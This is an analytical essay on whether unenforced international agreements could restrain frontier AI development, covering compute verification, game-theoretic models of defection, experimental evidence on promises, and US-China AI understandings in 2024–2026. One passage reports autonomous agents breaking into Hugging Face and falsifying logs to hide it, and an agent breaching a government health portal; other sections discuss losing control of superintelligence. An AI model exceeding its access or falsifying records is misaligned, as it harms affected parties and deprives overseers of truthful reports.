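# International agreements to separate or neutralise AI development, and whether unenforced guarantees deter defection

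## What is proposed, and what an unenforced guarantee is

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would have rival states agree to limit its development. In the simplest version, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each promise not to build systems above some level of capability. Either could still build them in secret, or withdraw openly once it had a head start, and no court, ally or international body would have a duty to punish it. Whether such a promise changes a state's behaviour is a long-standing question in diplomacy, and it remains unresolved for AI.

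Defection means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. An unenforced guarantee is a promise with no agreed penalty that anyone must impose if it is broken. Diplomats also use "guarantee" more narrowly, to mean a commitment to act if someone breaks a promise, whereas an assurance only states what its giver will or will not do. Even a guarantee in this narrow sense can be unenforced, because the guarantor may fail to act and face no consequences.

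The case for restraint concerns two hypothetical kinds of AI system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence (ASI) would far exceed them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country racing to build such systems first risks being overtaken, starting a war, or losing control of the technology. Regulation can stop competitors within a country from cutting corners on safety, but there is no sovereign to regulate countries, and the least careful developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

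They also doubt that the race is fully under way. China, at least in public, does not talk or act as if it is trying to beat the United States to ASI, though it might start if it came to believe American claims about a race. This matters for promises because two states that would rather not race may only need to be convinced about each other, while two that want to race need something strong to hold them back. American industry leaders tend to assume that both sides want to race. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote on 30 November 2026 that pausing development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

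### Three kinds of arrangement

One proposal is separation, which would confine advanced AI development to one agreed site or one jointly run institution. Rendall and colleagues trace proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research back to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch Plans, the American schemes of 1946 for putting atomic energy under an international authority. If the site lies on neutral ground, the arrangement is also a form of neutralisation, which means placing a territory or activity outside the rivalry of the powers by treaty. One practical advantage of separation is that any large training run elsewhere is itself a breach, so inspectors need not argue about its purpose. Rendall and colleagues think separation faces some of the same obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy.

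Restriction leaves AI development where it is and bans or caps it everywhere. The campaigner Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls for an outright ban. In the US Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, though a US law would not bind a laboratory in Shanghai. Under a cap, which is more technical, states forbid training runs above a set size and allow smaller ones. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, bases his analysis on such a cap, taken from a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Barnett works at MIRI, which favours a halt to frontier development, so he is assessing the feasibility of a policy he supports.

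Under mutual guarantees of conduct, each party states how it will behave and relies on the others to do the same, without relocating or banning the work. The few understandings between Washington and Beijing on AI are of this kind. A recent example from industry is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) dates to 30 November. OpenAI proposes evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. It says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and it asks every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment.

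In practice the kinds overlap. For instance, Barnett's cap would also move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, which is a limited form of separation.

### What can stand behind a promise

Some promises have no enforcement behind them, and OpenAI's appeal is close to this. A laboratory that ignores the appeal faces no penalty, and one that signs up and cheats risks its reputation only if somebody notices. OpenAI admits that it is making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. It was in this position when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it calls a real competitive cost.

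Verification, which means checking whether parties comply, is a separate kind of support. OpenAI took a small step towards it by publishing its models' perplexity over time (perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI treats it as a rough IQ). This could give the industry a common measure, but a rival state would not stake its security on a self-reported number. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on frontier development. Barnett cites the precedent of the START treaties on nuclear weapons, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring despite deep mutual distrust.

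A promise can also hold because cheating gains the cheater very little. Defection is attractive when it allows a breakout, a rush to the forbidden capability before others can respond. If the others would notice within weeks and could restart their own programmes at once, the cheater would only return to the old race with a short lead, and no one would need to punish it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan tries to design a slowdown on this principle. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a rougher version that needs no treaty, a "Threat of Sabotage" world in which states hold back because rivals could see a dangerous project and wreck it. They think it stays stable only while both visibility and the potential for sabotage remain high, and they are not confident that either will.

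Punishment, or enforcement, means penalties or forcible measures that follow a detected breach. It is common in domestic law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, threatens developers with fines set as a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*, and a standing AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models. No body has comparable authority over the United States or China. Barnett writes that a restraint regime probably needs credible deterrence, including, in extreme cases, military force against a violator's AI projects. He concedes that leaders might not commit to this, but argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI would be frightened enough to follow through.

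That reply seems too quick, because a state that strikes a nuclear-armed rival's data centres could lose cities, a far greater loss than the money and position it would give up by halting its own programme. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war over activity that looks harmless from outside, though they accept that a state might take the risk if it saw the other's AI visibly running away. If they are right, the threat of military punishment is least believable in the early months of a breach, when it would do the most good.

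An agreement can have verification without enforcement, or enforcement without verification, though discussions of AI treaties often blur the two. Inspectors could find and report a hidden data centre without any other party having to respond. The START treaties were close to this, since no third party had a duty to punish whichever superpower cheated, and the injured side's remedy was to stop complying itself. States could also set severe penalties for keeping a copy of a banned AI model, but Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of such a model an unsolved problem. A state that had destroyed every copy could not prove it, and one that had kept a copy would have little to fear from the penalty.

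### Compute as a point of control

Most of the restriction proposals assume that governments can see and count the hardware. Compute means the chips and processing used to train and run AI systems. People measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, and running that system is called inference.

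Training a frontier AI model is conspicuous. Barnett estimates that it takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for training. A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and they rely on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and the lithography machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, end up in relatively few large data centres. Inspectors working under a treaty could therefore track new chips from the factory to registered sites and install monitoring there to distinguish permitted work from forbidden training. Satellite images, power consumption and supply-chain records would provide some check on sites that a state will not open to inspectors.

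This has gaps even at the start. Smuggled chips leave no paperwork, a state that expects a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and militaries may refuse to declare what is in their own data centres. The absolute number of missing chips matters, rather than their share, so even if 99% of the world's chips were registered, the last 1% might still be enough for one large illegal run. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, which spreads a single run over many small clusters, each under the limit. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to watch for the data traffic that distributed training produces, though he accepts that a competent state might get round the traffic checks.

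The harder problem is that the amount of compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as researchers find better methods. The estimates that Barnett collects range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year. If a dangerous capability needs 100,000 GPUs today, and inspectors can reliably find any cluster of more than 100, the requirement has to fall by a factor of 1,000 before a cheat can hide. By simple compounding, with chips and training time held constant, that takes a little over six years at the slow rate and about twenty months at the fast rate. The designers of a treaty would have to choose a threshold without knowing how fast the requirement would fall.

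They could also try to slow the research, and Barnett thinks some limits on research are unavoidable if the restraint is to last more than a few months. But the treaty would then have to cover ideas, which satellites can't detect. His best suggestion is to monitor the researchers. Few people can advance the frontier, regular interviews would cover many of them, and others might notice their absence if a government recruited a group of them into a secret programme. This would stop working once AI systems could do the research themselves. Rendall and colleagues are more pessimistic about the long run and expect better algorithms to eventually make ASI possible on widely accessible hardware.

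Finished models are even harder to control. The weights of the top openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a model that took tens of thousands of GPUs to train will run on a few. Training also normally leaves many saved copies across many machines. An agreement that takes effect before anyone has trained a dangerous model can therefore focus on large data centres, while a later one would have to cover every small cluster able to run a stolen copy.

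Barnett also sorts the ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them. He rates algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, but rates states' refusal of inspection and the lack of deterrence and enforcement as reversible. If he is right, governments could still add inspections and penalties to a weak agreement later, as long as it had kept the dangerous model from being created. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but adding enforcement later does seem easier than recovering a leaked model.

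### What binds anyone in December 2026

No binding international agreement limits the development of frontier AI.

The closest existing agreement is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, open for signature since September 2024, which OECD analysts (2026) call the first legally binding international instrument on AI. It covers whether the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it sets no limit on capability or training size. The Council of Europe lists 21 signatories, including every G7 member. China has not signed, and Hoxtell (2025) cites this in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* as one source of doubt about the treaty's legitimacy.

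The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first AI treaty, was not in force at the last count, in September 2026. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), drawing on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, reported that it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and had one. The European Union provided that one on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Until they ratify, signatories must still, under general treaty law, not defeat the convention's purpose. Once it takes effect, a conference of the parties will interpret the text and monitor its application, but the conference will be neither a court nor a sanctioning body, so the treaty will have little means of punishing violations.

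The EU's AI Act is binding and backed by fines, but it is the internal law of one bloc. It requires developers who sell in the EU to document their models and summarise their training data, but it does not limit how capable a model may be.

The other initiatives are political. On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit was never meant to produce a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate Paris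 Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. In *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, Berliner Zeitung describes the Bridgetown text as a political appeal and says it found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Shortly before the summit, negotiators in Geneva extended their talks on the narrower issue of autonomous weapons to 2028.

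## When a promise with no enforcer can hold: the theory

Thomas Hobbes made the classic case against unenforced promises in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", because whoever keeps a promise first has no assurance that the other side will do the same. His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who cheats. States have no sovereign above them, so by this argument their promises should be worth little. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows more exactly when he is right.

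### Cheating for a short-term gain

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two states have promised to hold back, and each must decide whether to comply or cheat. Say that a state gets 5 points if it cheats alone, 3 if both comply, 1 if both cheat, and 0 if it complies while the other cheats. Cheating scores higher whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both cheat and get 1 each, though both would have got 3 by complying. A promise made beforehand changes none of these numbers, so if the states meet only once, Hobbes is right that a promise with no enforcer will not hold.

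But states deal with each other year after year. Suppose they play the same game in rounds, and each complies until it catches the other cheating, then cheats in every later round. Let d, the discount factor, be what a point in the next round is worth today. It is close to 1 for a patient government and near 0 for one that cares only about the present. It also depends on the chance that the relationship ends, so if an outside event has a 20% chance of ending it each round, d cannot be above 0.8.

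Complying for ever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). Cheating earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both by (1 − d), a state complies if 3 is at least 5(1 − d) + d, which rearranges to:

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

So a government that values the next round at least half as much as this one will keep its word. The agreement is self-enforcing, meaning each party prefers to keep it as long as it expects the others to. The only punishment is that the injured side stops complying too.

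The cheat may talk the injured side out of carrying out that threat, because after a breach both sides would still do better by returning to restraint than by racing for ever. A shorter punishment is easier to believe but deters less. Suppose the injured side races for two rounds and then forgives. The cheat gains 2 points from cheating and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so deterrence requires d + d² to be at least 1, which means d must be at least about 0.62. A single round of punishment is never enough, because the loss only equals the gain and comes later.

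This assumes that the victim notices after one round. If detection takes k rounds, the cheat collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 0.5. With four rounds, d must be at least about 0.84. A government with a d of 0.9 keeps its promise if the others would catch it within six rounds and breaks it if they would need seven. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even when they have no power to punish it, by shortening the period in which the cheat gains.

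### When cheating could win for good

In this game a cheat always ends up back in the race. The worry about AI is that it might not. Suppose that detection takes one round, and that by then the cheat has won the race for good with probability w. Winning is worth 5 a round from then on, while failing to win means going back to 1 a round. The condition for keeping the promise becomes:

d(1 − w) ≥ 0.5

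If d is 0.9, the promise holds as long as w is below about 0.44. If w is above 0.5, no promise holds, however patient the government is, because d cannot exceed 1. Slow detection makes a promise harder to sustain. If detection takes four rounds, the condition becomes d⁴(1 − w) ≥ 0.5, and the same government will cheat once w passes 0.24. Slow detection presumably also raises w, because it gives the cheater a longer head start.

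The limit of 0.5 is generous because it assumes permanent victory is worth 5 points a round, the same as an ordinary round of cheating. People who want to race tend to think the prize is much larger. If victory were worth 50 a round, a government with a d of 0.9 would break its promise once w passed about 0.04. If victory were worth only 1 a round, the same as carrying on the race, w would no longer matter and the promise would hold whenever d was at least 0.5, as before. Leaders' beliefs about what they would win therefore matter at least as much as how quickly inspectors work.

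*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) examines a related problem, in which developers can move faster by skipping safety precautions. A developer that skips them risks a disaster, which would wipe out its gains, and exposure, which would cost it the revenue from its current products. When the race is short, exposure hardly matters, because the final prize is worth far more than that revenue (100 a round against 4 in the paper's short-race simulations). If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, the paper's formulas imply that everyone would be better off with safe development once the risk of disaster passes one third, but that unsafe development keeps spreading until the risk passes about 78%.

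Their main, more hopeful finding is that the conflict eases when some competitors have many more connections than others and so influence many of the rest. That could help in an industry of many firms, but it would help little in a race between two states.

### When both sides would rather hold back

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does best by cheating while the other state complies, whereas in a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, it does best when both comply.

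| What one side gets | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 3 | 4 |
| It defects, the other complies | 5 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 |
| It complies, the other defects | 0 | 0 |

A state's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. If the other complies, complying is worth 4 and defecting 3. If the other defects, complying is worth 0 and defecting 2. If a state believes the other will comply with probability p, complying is worth 4p on average and defecting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Complying is at least as good if p is at least 2/3. A state that sees only a 60% chance that its rival will comply will race, even if both want restraint.

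Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the view of those who want to race as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. Swapping the top two payoffs gives exactly the trust dilemma in the table. Much of the argument about AI treaties therefore depends on whether a government would rather have the most powerful AI to itself or have nobody build it. The two authors themselves think racing is in nobody's interest. They accept that it may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and point out that a state can influence what its opponent does.

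In a trust dilemma, the parties lack only confidence in each other, and talk could supply that without any threat of a penalty. Suppose two governments are each 60% sure the other will hold back, and one promises to do so. If the promise raises the other's confidence to 70%, and that is enough, the other will hold back too. The first government can foresee this, so it now has an interest in keeping its promise.

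The game theorist Robert Aumann raised an objection to this in 1990. A government that secretly intends to defect gets 3 if the other side complies and 2 if the other side defects, so it has good reason to promise restraint. An honest government makes the same promise, because it gets 4 if the other side complies and 0 if the other side defects. Since both kinds of government would make the promise, it carries no information, and a listener who was 60% sure beforehand that the government would comply should still be 60% sure afterwards.

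The objection seems to apply fully to AI, since a state that plans to race gains if its rival stops advancing. A more informative signal would be an action that a state planning to defect could not take without putting its plan at risk, such as letting inspectors into its largest data centres.

### What people do with promises

Aumann's argument concerns players who calculate perfectly, but people in experiments behave differently. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) took up Hobbes's question by comparing groups who could make promises, groups who could punish each other, and groups who could do both. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, gives the figures from this line of experiments, including some in which groups wrote their own rules.

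In each round, the players received tokens and divided them between a shared pool and an outside investment with a fixed return of five cents. The pool paid well unless the group overused it, as a fishery does. Nobody could talk for the first ten rounds. After that, some groups met face to face before every round, agreed on what each person would put in, and went back to their terminals to decide in private. They learned afterwards how much the group had put in, but not who had broken the agreement.

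When each player had 10 tokens, silent groups earned 37% of the maximum available return, and groups that talked earned close to 100%. Players broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 opportunities, or 5%. With 25 tokens the temptation was greater:

| Arrangement, with 25 tokens each | Share of maximum return | Defection rate |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
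| Fines without talk | 39% before costs | – |
| One talk, then fines | 85% (69% after costs) | – |
| Groups that agreed on their own fines | 93% | 4% |
| Groups that could have done so but did not | 56% | 42% |

Players had to pay a fee to fine someone, and when they could not talk, these costs cancelled out the gains from fining. Some players also retaliated against those they suspected of fining them. Promises alone worked better, even though the only penalty for breaking one was a scolding from players who did not know who had broken it. Ostrom reports that a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make a cheat return to the agreement.

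The groups that agreed on their own fines did best, but there were only four of them, out of six that had the option. Those four may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the gap between 93% and 56% probably overstates the effect of the fines.

Other experiments also suggest that promises increase cooperation. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (1.01). Face-to-face discussion had a larger effect (1.21) than written messages (0.46). *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 187 results, found a smaller effect for punishment (0.70), though the two reviews cover different experiments. In the experiment described in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, informal agreements improved cooperation but letting people punish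 each other did not.

So Hobbes was too pessimistic, at least about small groups playing for small sums, but it is much less clear whether the same is true of states. Ostrom explains the results by norms, since most people feel bound by a promise and get angry when someone breaks one. A government's promise has to survive changes of leader, and the people who carry it out did not take part in making it. Much diplomacy is also conducted through written statements, for which the measured effect is less than half as large. Raising the stakes from 10 tokens to 25 more than doubled the rate of defection, and a race to superintelligence would raise them much further. Statistical studies of treaties are more direct evidence about how states behave.

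A bigger difference is that no player in Ostrom's experiments could win for good by cheating, so w, as defined earlier, was zero. The experiments therefore provide a lot of evidence about promises in ordinary repeated dealings, but almost none about a promise not to try to seize a permanent advantage.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that such a dash would be irrational even for a state that could win. The title refers to calls for an American "Manhattan Project" to build advanced AI before China does.

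Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that they think any case for racing needs. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that states are rational, put their own survival first, and know what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds both assumptions should not want to race, but they do not defend the assumptions themselves.

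Their first reason is war. A rival that saw the American project nearing completion would expect to lose its security for good. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The United States could avoid this danger only if the rival did not understand the stakes, could not see how far the project had got, or expected to win itself. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that states are informed. The second is unlikely, they argue, because the data centres are so large and spies are hard to keep out. The third requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

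The second reason is that the leader could lose control of its own AI. A lead is decisive only if AI capabilities rise very fast, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. But fast progress also leaves little time to learn how to control the system, which could presumably defeat its owner's army if it could defeat any other.

The third is that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

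If these arguments are right, winning alone is worse than mutual restraint, and the race is a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their table matches these payoffs only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that the other will too.

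This is why they think an agreement needs verification but probably not enforcement. They do not expect a public promise to be enough, since no realistic commitment could outweigh a state's survival. Verification does not change the payoffs, but it shows each side that the other is complying. It need not be perfect, and they expect a combination of satellites, whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips to be good enough. They see little need for penalties because no state would want to build superintelligence if it had even limited trust that others were not building it.

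They contrast this with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In their view the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough", which still relies on the possibility of force, even though nobody has promised to use it.

The figure of one in nine is too optimistic. Katzke and Futerman argue that the confidence a state needs falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens, but this is true only if the other payoffs stay the same. The required confidence depends on how much a state loses by defecting on a partner who complies (here 10 − 2 = 8) compared with how much it loses by being the only one to comply (here 1 − 0 = 1). If the rival gained a decisive military advantage, the second loss would be enormous. If complying alone is worth −100 rather than 0, a state needs to be about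 93% sure that the other will comply.

One of their examples supports this. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it goes ahead, and would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. A treaty could still be worth having, but it would need good inspections.

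### Leaders who doubt the danger or expect to win

The argument also depends on leaders fearing that they could win the race and then lose control of the superintelligence. Suppose, as in the first game, that mutual restraint is worth 3 and having superintelligence alone is worth 5, but that the winner has a probability q of losing control and ending up with 0. Racing against a state that complies is then worth 5(1 − q), which is more than 3 whenever q is below 40%. A leader who puts the risk at 10% expects 4.5 from racing and wants to cheat. One who puts it at 50% expects 2.5 and would prefer that both hold back. Two leaders negotiating with each other could therefore have different incentives because they estimate the risk differently.

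The cautious leader also has to guess whether its rival is cautious too. In the trust dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a 35% chance that the rival doubts the danger and will cheat leaves the leader less than two-thirds confident that the rival will cooperate, which is too little to justify cooperating itself. Both sides may then race even if both are cautious.

Katzke and Futerman assume that leaders are well informed, so they could fairly reply that their argument doesn't cover a leader who ignores the danger. But they also say that experts disagree about how hard superintelligence would be to control, and they take no position on the odds themselves. A rational leader who has read all the evidence could still put the odds above or below 40%.

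Overconfidence causes a similar problem, because a leader who expects to win a mutual race will not mind one very much. If a mutual race is worth 3 rather than 2 in the trust dilemma, the confidence in the other side needed to cooperate rises from two thirds to three quarters. If it is worth more than 4, the leader no longer wants an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the American government's AI Action Plan of 2025, which calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. This is political language and may not reflect anyone's estimate of the odds, but it does not suggest that the government fears winning.

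A state that thinks it is ahead also has less reason to attack its rival's data centres, which weakens the argument from war.

Unenforced promises are more likely to hold if superintelligence would not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would allow the winner to dominate everyone else completely, and they note that without such an advantage the losers might catch up in time. A state could then recover from being the only one to comply, and a cheat would be unlikely to win for good. The situation would be closer to the ordinary repeated game, in which reasonably patient states keep their promises if they can detect cheating quickly. Fear of a decisive advantage makes leaders take a treaty seriously, but it also makes an unenforced treaty hard to trust.

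### Inspection that reveals too much

In both games, verification does much of what an enforcer would do. It shortens the time a cheat has before the others respond, and it raises each side's confidence in the other. States still often refuse it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer an explanation, which Katzke and Futerman summarise. Inspectors have to see enough to establish that a state is complying, but what they see may also help its rival in a war. Checking that an army does not have one kind of weapon can reveal which other kinds it has. Nobody trusts an agreement that gives inspectors too little access, but a state may prefer to pay for an arms race if they would get too much.

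The repeated game can include the burden of inspection. Suppose inspection lowers a complying state's payoff by c points a round, so that mutual restraint is worth 3 − c. The condition for keeping the promise becomes dᵏ ≥ (2 + c)/4. Loose monitoring that doesn't lower the payoff but takes four rounds to catch a cheat requires a d of at least 0.84, as before. Close inspection that catches a cheat after one round and lowers the payoff by 1 point requires only 0.75. If it lowers the payoff by 1.5 points, the threshold rises to 0.875, making the promise harder to keep than under loose monitoring. At 2 points, restraint is worth no more than an open race, so the states gain nothing from an agreement.

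How much inspections expose a state depends on the technology. Katzke and Futerman draw on Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023), who argue that arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones and when the technology is not woven into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on it. States could also keep those data centres separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn little else. Katzke and Futerman also expect states to accept some exposure because a race would be so dangerous.

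The weak point is telling permitted training runs from forbidden ones. Companies also train ordinary commercial models in very large data centres, so an inspector who could tell the difference might also learn trade secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that the task would get harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less compute, and developers are already making progress on both. Inspectors would then have to examine more and smaller sites, and examine them more closely, so inspection would become more burdensome just as cheating became easier to hide. Chips that could report what kind of work they had done, without revealing the work itself, might reduce that burden.

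## Promises already made about AI: the US-China understandings and company commitments

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and that the two governments should talk about AI and tell each other about accidents. If the American account is right, they have also agreed that AI should not take major military action by itself. Neither has promised the other to limit how capable its AI becomes. Some AI companies have gone further by promising to stop development if it became too dangerous. Nobody has a duty to punish a breach of any of these promises.

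### Nuclear weapons, 2024

President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping reached the first understanding in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments recorded in writing that the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The governments did not define human control or arrange inspections. A president could follow an AI system's recommendation to launch, based on its interpretation of radar data, and still keep the promise.

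The United States gave up nothing by agreeing, because its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already made human control its policy. China probably gave up nothing either, since few leaders would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war. The one plausible reason to cheat is that a state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might want retaliation to be automatic. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for that purpose. Otherwise, a state would gain almost nothing by breaking the promise. Both states would probably behave the same way without it, so its survival is weak evidence that promises deter defection.

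### The Washington summit, September 2026

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the Biden administration left office without holding a second round. AI came up again under President Donald Trump as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue within those negotiations took place in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

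Xi visited Washington later that month, and each government then published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI, which are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses the term SI, for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses AI. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese.

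The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new name for the technology. Within a day of the summit, China's foreign ministry had declined to confirm this, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Something similar had happened after the leaders' summit in Beijing in May, when both governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts and concludes that they meant different things by the term.

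The incident channel is the most concrete part of the September agreement, and some have compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold and probably hire technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that they would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

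Accidents of roughly this kind have already happened. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Suppose an American AI agent disabled a Chinese power station by mistake. Washington would want to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered it. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so Aumann's objection to unenforced promises applies here too. The message would be more believable if it came with something a deliberate attacker would struggle to supply, such as the agent's full logs or a shutdown that Beijing could observe. Those logs might also reveal how the system works, and Triolo says that how long the channel lasts will depend on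 how well it protects sensitive information.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American official on relations with China, said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions, telling the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he said on another occasion that later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

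Shared testing methods could be more useful in the long run than the channel. Inspectors under any future treaty would need an agreed way to judge whether a model had crossed a limit, and the two governments could start developing that method without first agreeing on the limit. It is unclear whether the round of talks planned for November took place.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account, which came out first, was that both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes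 him, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese version of Xi's remarks.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave it | Bessent, in a television interview | State media, reporting Xi's remarks |
| What it covers | "any military decisions that SI makes" | "safety risks of artificial intelligence" |
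| The role of humans | They should "always be involved" | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Autonomous action | SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" | Xi's reported remarks on AI do not mention it |
| What the two sides would do | Launch no major operation without a human involved | "strengthen communication and coordination" |

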